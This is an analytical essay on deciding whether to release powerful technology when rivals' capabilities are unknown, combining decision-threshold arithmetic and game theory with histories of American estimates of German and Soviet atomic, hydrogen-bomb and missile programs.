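# Deploying powerful technology when rivals' capabilities are hidden

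## The choice between releasing, waiting and finding out more

Companies and governments that build powerful technology often have to decide what to do with it before they know what their competitors have built. This happens with weapons, with secret knowledge of software flaws, and with artificial intelligence, where a company can run its strongest system internally before outsiders see it.

Suppose a laboratory has finished a system that is both useful and dangerous. Deployment means putting the system to any use, whether by releasing it to the public, giving it to a few chosen users, running it inside the organisation or, for a weapon, building and fielding it. A rival may already have a matching capability, meaning its own system that can do roughly the same things, whether or not it has revealed it. If so, the laboratory may lose its position by holding back and prevent little harm.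 But release may create the danger that the laboratory feared from the rival if the rival has nothing.

The laboratory can release, wait, or try to find out more. Finding out more is often the obvious answer, but it takes time, and the laboratory is also waiting while it investigates.

### Three unknowns and two errors

Asking whether a rival has the technology involves several questions, including whether it has a matching capability now. Its public products are weak evidence because they show only the minimum it can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between AI firms and assumes that rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag.

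The laboratory also does not know its lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the capability the laboratory has today. The rival lacks the capability whether the lead is two weeks or five years, but the two cases call for very different behaviour. If the lead is two weeks, waiting protects the world for no longer than that, while a five-year lead leaves time to build defences.

The laboratory also has to consider whether its actions will speed up the rival. Releasing a technology shows that it can be built, and sometimes how. Even a warning can have this effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose published evidence of a danger also leads a competitor to infer that the laboratory has made progress. Spying on the rival may not reveal how it would respond, because it may not have decided yet.

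A laboratory can misjudge its rivals in two ways. A false alarm is believing that a rival has, or will soon have, a matching capability when it does not. A missed rival is believing that no rival has one when a rival has it or is close. These mistakes do harm only when somebody acts on them, and they harm different people. A laboratory that acts on a false alarm releases a dangerous system for no good reason, and the harm falls on the public, including people who had no say in the matter. The laboratory may even profit for a while. When a laboratory misses a rival and waits, it is the first to suffer, by losing customers or military position, followed by anyone who would have used the system for protection. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the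 atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

### A worked example

Put made-up costs on the four possible outcomes. The units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter.

| | No rival has the system | A rival has the system |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 12 |

Let p be the probability that a rival has a matching capability. Releasing has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p, and waiting has an expected loss of 12p. These are equal when p = 0.5, so the laboratory should release if p is higher and wait if it is lower.

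For the general rule, write H1 for the harm of release when no rival has the system, H2 for the harm that release adds when one does, and L for the loss from waiting when one does. Release is the cheaper choice when

p > H1 / (L + H1 − H2).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 10 / (12 + 10 − 2) = 0.5. If the loss from waiting falls from 12 to 4, the threshold rises to 10 / (4 + 10 − 2), or about 0.83, so the laboratory needs to be about 83% sure about its rival before release makes sense. If the loss falls to 2, the threshold reaches 1 and release is never better than waiting.

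Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the rule, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. In the laboratory's case, H is the extra loss from acting on a false alarm (10 instead of 0) and B is the extra loss from missing a rival (12 instead of 2). Both are 10, so the threshold is one half. When the loss from waiting drops to 4, B falls to 2 while H stays at 10.

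The 2 is the most doubtful figure. It assumes that one more dangerous system adds little harm once another is available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find several flaws in a similar argument, that an AI company can safely weaken its safeguards when a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. Accidents increase with the number of users. A criminal may not know that the competitor's model exists, or may find two models more useful together than either alone. The assumption also fails if the rival has the system but hasn't released it, because a release then adds about as much danger as it would if there were no rival. Setting H2 to 10 for that case returns the threshold to 0.83, so it matters a good deal whether the rival has deployed its system or only built it.

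The other two unknowns affect the threshold by changing H1. If the rival is only months behind, release mostly brings forward harm that was coming anyway, so H1 is smaller. An H1 of 5 would lower the threshold to 0.33. If release would instead push an idle rival into building its own system, H1 might rise to 15 and the threshold to 0.6.

### What finding out is worth

At a probability of 0.5, the laboratory's expected loss is 6 whether it releases or waits. If it could learn the truth first, half the time it would find a rival, release and lose 2, and half the time it would find none, wait and lose nothing. Its expected loss would then be 1, so perfect knowledge is worth up to 5 units. It is worth much less to a laboratory that is already fairly sure, because at a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 it reduces the expected loss by only 1.

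No source is perfect, but one that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a rival has the system, would still halve the expected loss from 6 to 3 when the probability that the rival has it is 0.5. The source is useless when that probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Below 0.2, a laboratory would wait even after hearing that the rival had the system, and above 0.8 it would release even after hearing that the rival did not. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same three zones for tuberculosis: do not treat, test first, and treat without testing. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision, and even then its cost may outweigh the gain.

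For the laboratory, much of the loss from investigating comes from delay. Suppose 3 of the 12 units of waiting loss build up during the inquiry. A laboratory that finds a rival and then releases now loses 5 units instead of 2, and the expected loss from investigating first rises from 3 to 4.2. That is still less than 6, but a slower or less reliable inquiry might bring it to 6 or more.

A laboratory can also release a system in part. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. In the paper's model, public release equips both sides at once, and withholding leaves both with the older technology. Releasing the system to defenders first gives them time to make repairs before attackers have it. Suppose such a limited release led to a loss of 3 with no rival and 5 with one. It would then have the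 lowest expected loss of the three options for any probability of a rival between 0.3 and 0.7, the range in which the laboratory is least sure what to do.

### Where the numbers come from, and whose they are

In practice, someone has to guess the probability that the reasoning above treats as known, and people guess badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials thought 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they thought 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time.

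An error of that size can reverse the decision. In the version of the example where waiting loses only 4, a laboratory that is 90 per cent sure of its rival will release, because it expects to lose 2.8 by releasing and 3.6 by waiting. If the true probability is 57 per cent, the expected loss is about 5.4 from releasing and about 2.3 from waiting.

The officials answered survey questions, many about checkable facts such as defence spending, so the results measure their intuitions and are weaker evidence of what a team of analysts would conclude after months of work. The same article reviews earlier studies of real intelligence forecasts, which had mixed results, including one that found Canadian analysts too cautious. Still, the officials were especially prone to believing false statements. If that tendency carries over to judgements about rivals, an official asked whether a rival has the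 system would lean towards a false alarm, while one asked whether the rival lacks it would lean towards overlooking a real capability.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical odds were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather more information. But when they had to estimate the odds themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse.

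A company can lose more by waiting than the world does. Suppose a company loses 12 units by waiting, 8 of them in sales that go to its competitor. The world loses only 4, because the competitor gains the other 8. For any probability between 0.5 and 0.83, releasing is then best for the company, but waiting is best for the world.

Economic models of AI competition contain versions of this conflict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may wait too long in order to learn from their rivals'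 experiments.

### When the rival is deciding too

In one respect the rule works better for a doctor than for a laboratory, because a disease does not change in response to what the doctor is expected to do. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the threshold formula assumes the probability and the outcomes are independent. That assumption can fail when there is a rival, which may be building its system because it expects the laboratory to release one, while the laboratory may be planning to release because it expects the rival to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a similar trap for AI companies, in which each behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

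Game theory studies choices like these, where everyone's result also depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and a situation can have more than one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two sides each choose whether to build a superhuman AI system. Winning the race is worth 1, a catastrophe that ruins both sides is worth −9, and nothing is gained or lost if neither builds. If the other side pauses, building yields 1 × (1 − d) − 9d, where d is the probability that the winner's system causes the catastrophe. That is less than zero once d exceeds 0.1, so each side would rather pause as long as the other does. But if the other side builds, the danger exists either way, so each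 side prefers to build as well for the chance of winning. Both pausing and both building are therefore equilibria. Which one they end up in depends on what each believes about the other, so the essay places the difficulty in verification and assurance.

Those beliefs are hard to form when information is private, meaning that each competitor knows only its own capability. A strategy then has to cover several cases. A laboratory that has the system may behave differently from one that lacks it, and a rival that can't tell which it faces must choose a response that allows for both. In an equilibrium under private information, each possible kind of competitor does the best it can given what the other kinds would do. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) notes that the results are often worse than if all the players had been fully informed.

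When information is public, every competitor knows the others' capabilities. This is a bigger change than in the worked example, where the laboratory learned the truth but its rival's behaviour stayed the same. Free information cannot leave a lone decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. But when both sides know each other's capabilities, both may act differently, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this shared knowledge raises the risk of disaster in some races.

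## American nuclear weapons decisions, 1939 to 1955

Between 1939 and 1949 the United States overestimated one nuclear rival, Germany, and underestimated another, the Soviet Union. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove it to build its own, although Germany never came close. It then expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953, but Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. Within months President Harry Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without knowing whether the Soviet Union had already started on one.

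### The German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. This process, fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction can follow, slowly in a reactor or explosively in a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, had been thinking about chain reactions since that year and saw at once that fission might make them possible.

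Leo Szilard had good reasons to worry about Germany. Nuclear fission had been discovered there, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, had stayed. In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany had taken over the Czechoslovak uranium mines and stopped selling the ore, and that a Berlin institute was repeating American uranium experiments. The German army started a uranium project that autumn, but nobody in America could tell how far it got. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, later wrote in the New York Review of Books that a false fear of what Hitler might be doing spurred Roosevelt's decision to make the bomb a top priority.

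Szilard also tried to keep the subject out of the journals. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris, not to publish any finding that fission released extra neutrons. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, and its April paper estimated that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about uranium, and the Hamburg letter mentioned explosives.

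A second attempt, in 1940, worked better. American physicists agreed to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones until after the war. Some of the withheld papers concerned graphite, which can slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor if it is very pure. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941, apparently using impure samples, and concluded that it would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one factory in Norway. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the project, but a published American measurement would have exposed the mistake.

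Keeping fission research secret gave rivals a clue, because papers on the subject stopped appearing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force at Voronezh, he looked through the American journals in the university library to see how foreign colleagues had received the result. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

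The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. His reasoning was sound because they had been publishing rapidly on the most exciting subject in physics and were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. A rival that had never published would have given him no such evidence. His letter to Stalin probably did not decide whether the Soviet Union began its own bomb program, since Soviet agents had already sent Moscow details of a British study of the bomb.

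Late in 1944 the Americans learned that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Samuel Goudsmit drew this conclusion as scientific head of the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg that November, the mission found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the German project's leading physicists. The papers showed that the Germans still had no working reactor and no large plant for separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, kept the mission going until it had captured the German scientists and their equipment. In April 1945 it found a reactor in a cave at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. The German army had given up on building a bomb during the war early in 1942, just as the American project was moving from laboratories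 to factories.

The British then held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts became public in 1992. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. He guessed that such a bomb would need about a ton of separated uranium, far more than the true figure, though he worked out a much better estimate within about a week. The scientists had assumed that they were ahead of the Americans, so Germany had also failed to detect a rival's progress. Weizsäcker soon suggested that German physicists had not really wanted to succeed, and historians still argue over that claim. The scientists' surprise that first evening is better evidence than the explanations they put together afterwards. Donald Steury (2005) says in passing in *How the CIA Missed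 Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but neither the reactor at Haigerloch nor the transcripts support this.

The news from Strasbourg did not slow the American work. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people and had acquired other purposes. In September 1944, two months before Alsos reached the city, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1985 that he had heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had no prospect of building one, he asked to leave, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. He recalled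 that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the Pacific.

The United States learned the answer to the question that had started the project with eight months left to act on it, but by then almost nobody in charge would have decided differently because of it.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

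At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. He thought most officials had forgotten the scientists' forecasts or had never heard of them.

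Official estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb started out fairly close and then became less accurate. In October 1946 the intelligence analysts whose office soon became part of the CIA expected one between 1950 and 1953, but warned that any such forecast was educated guesswork. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was a remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force expected a Soviet bomb by 1952, the Army in 1960 and the Navy not until 1965.

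In July 1949 an interagency committee repeated the dates of mid-1950 and mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb. A covering memorandum from the State Department said the committee had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners wanted to be on the safe side. The memorandum also called the estimate the first based on solid intelligence. The committee had proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale, and a bomb that depended on heavy-water reactors alone could not come before mid-1951. The committee had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor, but the memorandum said nobody could rule out a graphite reactor.

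The Soviet Union already had one, and it had been making plutonium for the bomb since 1948. Flerov had taken a lack of news as a sign of secret work. The committee gave too much weight to a similar lack of news from a country that kept nearly everything secret.

The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified records, traces how the Americans found out. General Dwight Eisenhower gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests in September 1947, and an interim network was running by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. More flights followed, British planes sampled the same air mass north of Scotland,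 and the navy examined rainwater it had collected in Alaska and Washington. The company Tracerlab and the laboratory at Los Alamos separately analysed the dust and found that it came from a recent nuclear explosion. Air force analysts concluded that the bomb had used plutonium.

Hillenkoetter told Truman about the radioactivity on 9 September, in a memorandum described in the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Truman announced the test on 23 September. The detection lag, the time between a rival's act and its discovery, was five days to the first sample and 25 to the public announcement. The Soviets did not know that anyone could detect the test, and had hoped to hide it so that the Americans would not speed up their own program.

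That lag applies only to the explosion. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) inferred from the explosion that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running for about a year. The filters could not detect a matching capability while the Soviets were building it.

Truman (1949) told the public that his government had always taken into account the probability that other nations would develop atomic weapons. Three days earlier, CIA analysts who did not know that air filters had collected debris from a Soviet test had circulated a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told Congress in October that the error was only a few months. It was about ten months measured from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had allowed, but nearly four years from their most probable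 date.

### Why the estimate failed

Analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back, because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore and prewar geological surveys showed little inside the Soviet Union. But the Soviets were mining poor ore, some of it only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, and by 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

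There was a strong clue that the surveys were wrong. Late in 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity had no other plausible use. It would have been enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. A source at the plant later produced shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium works, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant matched his production figures.

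The CIA's analysts calculated that if the geological surveys were right, the Soviets could not have as much uranium as an informer's evidence implied, and they chose to believe the surveys. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, blamed hubris. Steury adds that many of the analysts were scientists who trusted geological data more than an informer, and that the CIA was preoccupied with Berlin and Italy. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's estimates office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic bomb.

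He also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, since the Soviets had help from spies and captured German scientists and knew that a bomb would work. But the timetable was better than he allows. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, 31 months before their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the absolute lower limit. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and its builders then took 32 months to reach a test. The analysts put the starting point about half a year too late, and made a larger error afterwards when they assumed that shortages would slow everything down.

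Some people found the date unsurprising for a different reason. According to TIME, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the air force, argued that the Soviets had known enough by 1945 that the real puzzle was why they had taken so long.

After the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence went from underestimating Soviet nuclear capabilities to overestimating them. In October 1949 air force intelligence judged that the Soviets could bomb targets in the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Later in the 1950s, American estimates of Soviet missiles were also too high.

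The United States had kept making nuclear bombs and had 56 in January 1949, so misjudging when the Soviet Union would get the bomb did not leave it defenceless. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb prompted a plan for massive American rearmament and gave Stalin more confidence to back North Korea's invasion of the South. Both might have happened even if the CIA had predicted the date correctly. The wrong estimate meant that the bomb surprised American officials, which made them want a quick response.

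### The hydrogen bomb

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss proposed a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb known as the "Super". Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program. The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer could keep adding more of it, so the size of the explosion had no natural limit. The physicist Edward Teller had championed the idea for years, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

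The commission consulted its scientific advisers, and eight of them met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super, a hydrogen bomb, within five years. It recommended more fission bombs, especially small ones for the battlefield, and backed research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. But no member supported a high-priority program for the Super.

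Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex holding that the United States should never build the Super. They wrote that using it would mean slaughtering civilians over a vast area, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but their argument did not depend on this. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms of the worked example, they put the loss from waiting so low that waiting was better however likely a Soviet Super was.

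The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, condemned the weapon in even stronger moral terms, but their annex tied American restraint to a proposal that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that instruments would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that in the meantime the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs.

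Both annexes relied on the size of the American stockpile, which few people in the debate knew. Bundy notes that George Kennan, who was advising the secretary of state on this question, never knew how many bombs the United States had.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. Its *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) told Truman that the Soviets could probably build one in about the time the United States would need, but doubted that the Super would let the United States destroy much more area by 1956 than additional fission bombs would. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, argued that the president could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead.

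In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) answered Smyth by arguing that a reversal during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Strauss expected the Soviets to build the bomb whatever the Americans did. He wrote that a "government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds or believe an American promise to hold back. He thought the weapon might take only about two years to develop, so a Soviet project begun some years earlier could be nearly finished. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that American restraint would not stop others and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon.

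None of these documents cites a source inside the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. Their judgments about the Soviets rest on the fission test, the wide knowledge of the basic idea, and opinions of Stalin. The judgment that the Soviets would go ahead was correct. Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons for some years, and a high-priority program began at about the same time as the American one. But Strauss's fear that the Soviets might be well along was mistaken, since they didn't test a true hydrogen bomb for another six years.

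On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb, but he had already decided. According to Oxford University Press's blog, he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting was over in seven minutes. In another account, which Bundy quotes, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In public he said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.

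A narrower option had been to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible and decide later whether to build it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the rearmament plan that followed, quotes a January 1950 paper that raised the question of whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge the later decisions. The program was bound to prejudge them, because the scientists had advised that only a full test would show whether a design worked. The United States had to build and explode a bomb to find out what it could do, and the Soviets would then learn from the explosion that such a bomb was possible.

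### Would waiting have cost much?

Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. He might also have asked how far behind the United States would fall if it waited to see Soviet progress first. In the 1970s, York tried to answer the second question using the dates of the actual tests. Yields are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons).

| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
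|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, with liquid fuel | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, a fission bomb with some fusion | about 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb suited to delivery by aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | a few megatons |

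The Soviets were nine months behind the Americans in building a hydrogen bomb if Joe 4 counts as one, and three years behind if it does not. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied Joe 4's fallout in 1953 and, according to the History News Network, objected to calling the device a hydrogen bomb, although it had produced a substantial fusion reaction. York agrees with the panel. Joe 4's design could not be scaled up without limit, and the American fission bomb King was probably more powerful.

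York then supposes that the United States had followed the committee's advice and that the Soviets had ignored the American example. The United States would still have tested King on time or earlier and continued its work on boosting. Joe 4 would have alarmed Washington in August 1953 and set off a crash program. Mike had come 33 months after Truman's decision, so a similar program starting in August 1953 would have produced a comparable test in the spring of 1956. York thinks it might have gone faster, because computers had improved and the boosting experiments would have provided useful data. He puts the American test between September 1955 and April 1956. In what he calls the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have been at most five months behind.

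York thinks it more likely that the Soviets would have been slower too, reaching a true hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, after an American test had shown them that a better design existed. He also sees some chance, well under one half, that delay would have let Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev agree to stop the weapon altogether. He considers that outcome valuable enough to justify a small risk.

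The dates support York's main point, but his five-month estimate is too precise. Mike was as big as a building and needed refrigerated fuel, whereas the Soviet bomb of November 1955 was dropped from an aircraft. Bravo, which used a dry fuel suited to a practical weapon, came 16 months after Mike. If the Americans had started late and taken the same two steps at the same interval, they would have reached Bravo in August 1957, 21 months after the Soviet bomb. York's estimate is still partly defensible, because American scientists had known about the dry fuel for years and might have skipped the first step.

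It is harder to estimate when the design that made Mike possible would have been invented without the crash program. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it early in 1951, during calculations for a test that the United States had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. York assumes that somebody would still have had the idea in time. But the Soviets, who started serious work in the same months as the Americans, did not find an equivalent until 1954, and an American team starting in 1953 might have been just as slow.

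Even a two-year gap would not have given the Soviets an immediate usable advantage, because a country needs several years to build a large number of weapons after a test. In 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 200. This argument is the strongest part of York's case, and it holds even if his dates are somewhat wrong.

York's more hopeful scenario depends on how much the Soviets learned from Mike. In a 1990 article now on the site of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue that Mike's fallout may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. They found that British scientists had learned this from the fallout of the 1955 Soviet test. But Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that his country could not yet get anything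 useful from Mike's debris. Soon after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, pressed his designers to finish the device that became Joe 4, which suggests that Mike did not immediately point them to a better one. The *Research note* in the journal *International Security* supports York's general analysis, but it observes that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and it attributes the Soviet decisions to internal pressures. American restraint might have slowed the last step of the Soviet program, but there is little sign that it would have kept the program from starting.

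Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote more bluntly in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued its work either way. His account weakens the argument of the majority, who hoped to lead by example, more than it weakens York's, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead.

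Strauss maintained that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, it would not have had time to catch up. Bundy calls this almost surely nonsense. He finds York persuasive on the technical question but not the political one, because any president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then seen an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. He thinks Truman made the right choice between the options he was given. Bundy's political argument is a serious objection to the feasibility of York's plan, though it concerns harm to a president more than harm to the country. The alarm after Joe 4 might also have produced a worse policy than the orderly crash program York imagines.

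Bundy complains that nobody showed Truman a third option, which was to propose that neither country test a large fusion device. The United States could have detected a violation with the filters that had picked up the Soviet test of August 1949, so the ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil. The ban would have allowed theoretical work, so each side could have kept preparing in secret, but neither could have been sure that its weapon worked without testing it. A Soviet test would have released the United States from the agreement within weeks. It is impossible to say whether Stalin would have accepted, because neither government ever raised the matter with the other. Fermi and Rabi had put the core of the idea in their annex, and Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to explain it further.

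## Estimating rivals who bluffed: Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons

Ten years after the atomic test surprised American analysts, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about long-range missiles when he had very few. Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq until 2003, denied having any banned weapons but left enough doubt that most governments did not believe him. American analysts overestimated both arsenals.

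### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of one in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States, and politicians called this expected lead the "missile gap."

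American air force intelligence had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and air force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The official 1956 estimate allowed for 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how CIA economists found the error. In photographs of the aircraft, they saw tail numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 25 to 29. The factory was building bombers in batches of five, while the air force had assumed batches of ten.

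Analysts kept the figure of 500 anyway, because they had derived it partly from the number of American targets they thought the Soviets wanted to hit, and their view of that had not changed. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast ten missiles some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The analysts admitted that their choice of 500 as the mark of a substantial force was arbitrary.

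Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history written inside the agency. But a panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not rushing, and the official forecasts began to fall.

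| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force's own forecast, February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies disagreed most in the August 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, now available from the U.S. State Department. The director of the CIA expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. All three forecasts were more than double the true figure.

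The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that his colleagues were discarding negative evidence. By April 1960 a joint group had examined about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that deploying about 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. Air Force analysts answered that the United States was looking in the wrong places, which was hard to disprove because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

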